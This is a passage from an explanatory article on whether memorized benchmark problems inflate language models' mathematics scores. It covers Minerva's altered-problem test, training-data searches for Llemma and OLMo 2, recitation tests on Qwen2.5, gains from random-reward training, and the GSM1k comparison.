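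Even this assumes that a single memorized problem would have changed the researchers' conclusion. They might reasonably have seen one point far below the diagonal and still found no clear bias. If they would have overlooked one such problem but not two, the same standard rules out only memorized shares of about 22% or more. A 22% share accounts for a little over 9 points of accuracy, and subtracting them would leave the model at about 34%, still far above PaLM 62B's 4.4%.

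The calculation also assumes that memory is all or nothing. A fall from 95% to 20% on a memorized problem would be easy to spot, but memory might only raise a problem's accuracy from 45% to 55%. With 64 attempts at a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error is about 6 percentage points for the measured accuracy and about 9 points for the difference between two such measurements. A real fall of 10 points on one problem would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

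Averaging over all twenty problems would reduce this sampling error to about 2 points. An average drop in accuracy of 10 points would then be noticeable, unless changes in difficulty hid it. But a difference of a few points would be hard to see in the paper's scatter plots.

These figures apply only to the 62B model, because the researchers did not run the altered problems on the 540B model.

The researchers chose only problems that Minerva had already answered correctly. This makes a small fall in accuracy likely even without memorization, so unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence against memorization than it would be with randomly chosen problems. Suppose the model solves nine out of ten versions of a typical problem 60% of the time, but happens to solve the tenth only 10% of the time. Majority voting would nearly always get the 60% versions right and often get the 10% versions wrong,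 so almost all the originals in the sample would be 60% versions. The altered problems would include the 10% versions at their usual rate, so the model's accuracy on them would average 55%.

A fall of about 5 points would therefore have been unsurprising in a model that had never seen MATH, so the lack of a clear fall under the smaller changes is slightly stronger evidence against memorization than it first appears. The same effect could explain part of the fall under the larger changes, because the more a problem changes, the less accuracy on the original predicts accuracy on the new version.

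## Contamination later found on mathematics benchmarks

Google released neither Minerva nor its training data, so outside researchers could not repeat Google's search of that data for MATH problems. They have since searched the training data of open models and tested whether other models can recite benchmark problems. They found a lot of contamination, but much less evidence that it accounts for most of what the models can do.

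### Searches of open training data

The closest open counterpart to Minerva is Llemma, whose developers trained an existing model further on mathematical web pages, scientific papers and code. The 34-billion-parameter version scored 43.1% on MATH with majority voting, almost the same as Minerva 62B's score. The developers searched for runs of 30 consecutive words or tokens that appeared in both a MATH test item and a training document. According to *Llemma*, about 7% of the test problems had a match, but only 0.6% of the published solutions did.

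The developers then read 100 randomly chosen matches between a problem and a web page. Besides the 49 pages with a different solution but the same answer, one page had MATH's own solution, 41 had no solution, and nine had a wrong or missing answer. Half of the pages therefore gave away the answer, yet the 34B model did no better overall on the problems with matches:

| Difficulty level | Problems with a match | Accuracy with a match | Accuracy without a match |
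|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Weighting the five levels by their number of matches gives a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point. The sampling error is nearly 2 points, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but it would hardly have changed a score based on 5,000 problems.

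One likely reason is that Llemma's training included each problem only a few times. Each matched problem appeared in about two web documents, and the training mixture implies that the 34B model made fewer than two passes over the web pages. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately contaminated needed around 100 copies before their scores jumped.

Lewkowycz and colleagues had searched Minerva's web pages for 100 MATH problems and found none. If Minerva's data had contained 7% of the test set, a random sample of 100 problems would have included about seven matches. But the 100 problems were not random. They were probably easier than average, and only 39 of Llemma's 370 matches were at the two easiest levels. Llemma's training data also ran to April 2023, two years after MATH came out, so copies had more time to spread. Minerva's data may have been cleaner, or the search may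 have missed some problems.

Later training data can contain far more of MATH. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the full training data of OLMo 2, an open general-purpose model, for problems from MATH-500, a widely used 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. Anand searched for a 25-word passage from the middle of each problem that was long enough, and found matches for 77 of 219 problems (35%). With 15-word passages, 183 of 346 problems matched, though shorter passages are more likely to match by chance.

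In a large collection of general web text, Anand found the 25-word run for only 6.8% of the problems. Most of OLMo 2's exposure therefore came from specialized mathematics data. Developers add such data to make a model better at mathematics, but doing so can also contaminate the model.

### Models that can finish the question

Outsiders can use the partial-prompt test when a model's training data is not public. They give the model the start of a problem and check whether it reproduces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025).

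One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It completed the question word for word, though nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with an unrelated question about divisors.

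The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly. AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used here are contest-style problem sets that came out after Qwen2.5.

| Model and problem set | Given 80% | Given 60% | Given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
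| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version specialized in mathematics, correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of these problems, but it does not show how many of them the model could have solved without having seen them.

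### Gains from random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain why training with random rewards had improved a model's score on MATH-500. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the correct attempts, and training makes attempts like those more likely. Earlier in 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues had assigned the rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse.

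Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain had to come from something the model had already learned. Wu and colleagues argued that this was mainly memorized answers. Their explanation involves the training algorithm's limit on changes to each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the algorithm counteracts random movement beyond that range in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so nothing counteracts a rise. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to write, which for a memorized problem would be the memorized solution.

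To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. A typical problem combines squares, cubes and fractions in five steps and has the answer 8586.00036544592. When rewarded for correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones, performance collapsed.

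Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination explained the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports that view, but long decimal arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in ways other than being new. The algorithm's bias toward likely tokens would also reinforce solutions the model was confident about because it could work them out.

The prompt format may also explain part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they put the problems in a chat format, which it had not learned to use. Much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without that format.

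*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers, and reports the same pattern in the newer Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. However, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues obtained large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using partly trained versions of OLMo 2. In one experiment, they replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on separate test problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%.

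That training included no questions whose answers the model could have recalled. Mao and colleagues think random rewards can make existing skills easier for a model to use. A gain from random rewards is therefore weak evidence of contamination by itself, and the main evidence of contamination in Qwen2.5 is that it can recite the problems.

### How reliable is the partial-prompt test?

A model can sometimes finish a problem it has never seen because the ending is predictable. AIME problems, for example, often end with a short request such as "Find *m* + *n*." Anand measured how often this causes false alarms by testing seven open models on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too recent for the models to have seen. The models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word 8.6% of the time when given 80% of it, and never when given 60% or less. Wu and colleagues' main figure,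 54.6%, comes from exact matches when models were given 60% of a problem, so false alarms of this kind are unlikely to explain it.

Scoring methods that accept near matches are less reliable. With one such method, Anand's test flagged the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left to complete, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left. Anand had expected stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" to cause at least 30% of all flags, but they caused only 21%. More often, the ending could be predicted from the start of the problem, for example when the last words repeated a quantity already defined.

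If models from several families can complete a problem, its ending is probably predictable, so Anand counted only completions that models from other families mostly failed to produce. At the 60% cutoff, such completions made up 11.4% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. None of the other five models exceeded 1.6%. The signal specific to Qwen2.5 also appeared at the other two cutoffs.

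The test can miss contamination too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. Anand found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training that model further, could finish only 2.6%. The extra training may have stopped the model from reciting the problems without removing the benefit of having seen them. Anand did not test whether the benefit remained, but recommends treating a negative result as weak evidence against contamination.

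*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) instead used probabilities, counting a problem as memorized if showing a model other problems from the same benchmark made that problem's text less probable. By this measure, four small recent models had memorized between 26% and 71% of MATH. But the measure also gave 15% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. The researchers' copy of MATH had nearly 10,000 problems, so it must have included many from the official training set, which makes these figures poor evidence about the test set.

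### Contaminated models on altered problems

Qwen2.5-Math gives some idea of how a contaminated model would do on a test like Minerva's. On the 115 test-set problems that Huang and colleagues altered, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct fell from 58.3% to 53.9% after the simple changes. This is a loss of five problems, which could easily be due to chance.

Neither Huang's team nor Wu's compared this small fall with the model's ability to recite MATH-500. The two results are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues tested the version without instruction training, on problems of every difficulty. Instruction training may reduce recitation. In Wu and colleagues' test, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B exactly completed 21.2% of MATH-500 problems at the 60% cutoff, while Anand found 8.8% for the instruction-trained version. Still, the comparison suggests that a contaminated model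 can nearly pass an altered-problem test.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on problems from the GSM8K training set, which its developers had used to train it, and on versions with new wording and numbers. One original problem asks for the average number of pages in Jack's six books, which make a stack 12 inches thick at 80 pages to the inch (160 pages). The altered version asks the same about Emily's five notebooks, which make a stack 15 inches thick at 90 pages to the inch (270 pages). The model solved 95.8% of the original problems and 96.2% of the altered ones.

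The researchers then made the model answer without writing out any steps. On problems from MATH's training set, which its developers had also trained it on, it got 49.3% of the originals right but only 31.3% of the altered versions. On grade school problems written too recently to be in its training data, it scored about the same on the original and altered versions, 23.3% and 22.2%. The model had memorized something about many of its training problems, but this made no difference to its GSM8K score when it could reason step by step.

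Minerva wrote out its steps on both the original and the altered problems, so the test could have missed this kind of memorization. Such memorization would not necessarily have inflated Minerva's score.

Lan and colleagues also ran the no-steps test on OpenAI's models with MATH-500. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the originals and 32.9% on the altered versions, which they took as evidence of contamination. GPT-5.1 showed no clear gap, scoring 39.6% and 37.6%. They did not claim to know why the two models differed.

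### Newly written problems

The recent grade school problems in that experiment came from GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modeled on GSM8K. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write the problems without language models, and matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K as closely as they could. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K or 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was probably no harder.

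In the final published version of the study, accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy, for example, fell by 6%, but it still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

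Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Zhang and colleagues call this figure *r*² in the abstract but give it as the correlation itself in the analysis. The Llemma models assigned the test text a high probability but showed almost no drop, while Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL assigned it a fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the latter model's training rewards had leaked information about the solutions. They concluded that contamination was only part of the explanation, and that developers might also have trained on similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8K scores.

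Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models did equally well on both sets. The developers might have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough to solve the new problems even if they had seen the old ones. The researchers favored the second explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems, and the company seemed unlikely to have filtered the data for just that one model.

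A comparison on harder mathematics also found no clear effect. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, reports results for 88 problems with solutions online and 126 for which a search found none. Five models passed about 1 percentage point more often on the problems with online solutions, and the difference was not statistically significant. A solution's presence online does not prove that a model trained on it, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a search of the training data.

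### Developers' filtering and MATH's present standing

Developers commonly remove training documents that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Anand notes that the developers of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, removed matches with MATH and other benchmarks from the later stages of training but not from the first and largest stage. This filtering should have removed many of the copies that Anand found in OLMo 2's specialized mathematics data, but it would not have affected copies in the general web text. Filters based on exact wording can also miss paraphrases.

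MATH is now too easy to distinguish the strongest models. The best models were already scoring above 90% by early 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. The case that AI can do mathematics no longer depends on benchmark scores. In 2026, AI systems solved long-standing open problems, and they could not have memorized the answers because nobody knew them.

Contamination still matters when comparing models by those scores, since a few points of inflation can change which of two similar models ranks higher. It also matters when researchers credit a new training method with a gain on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on that benchmark after training with rewards unrelated to the correct answers.
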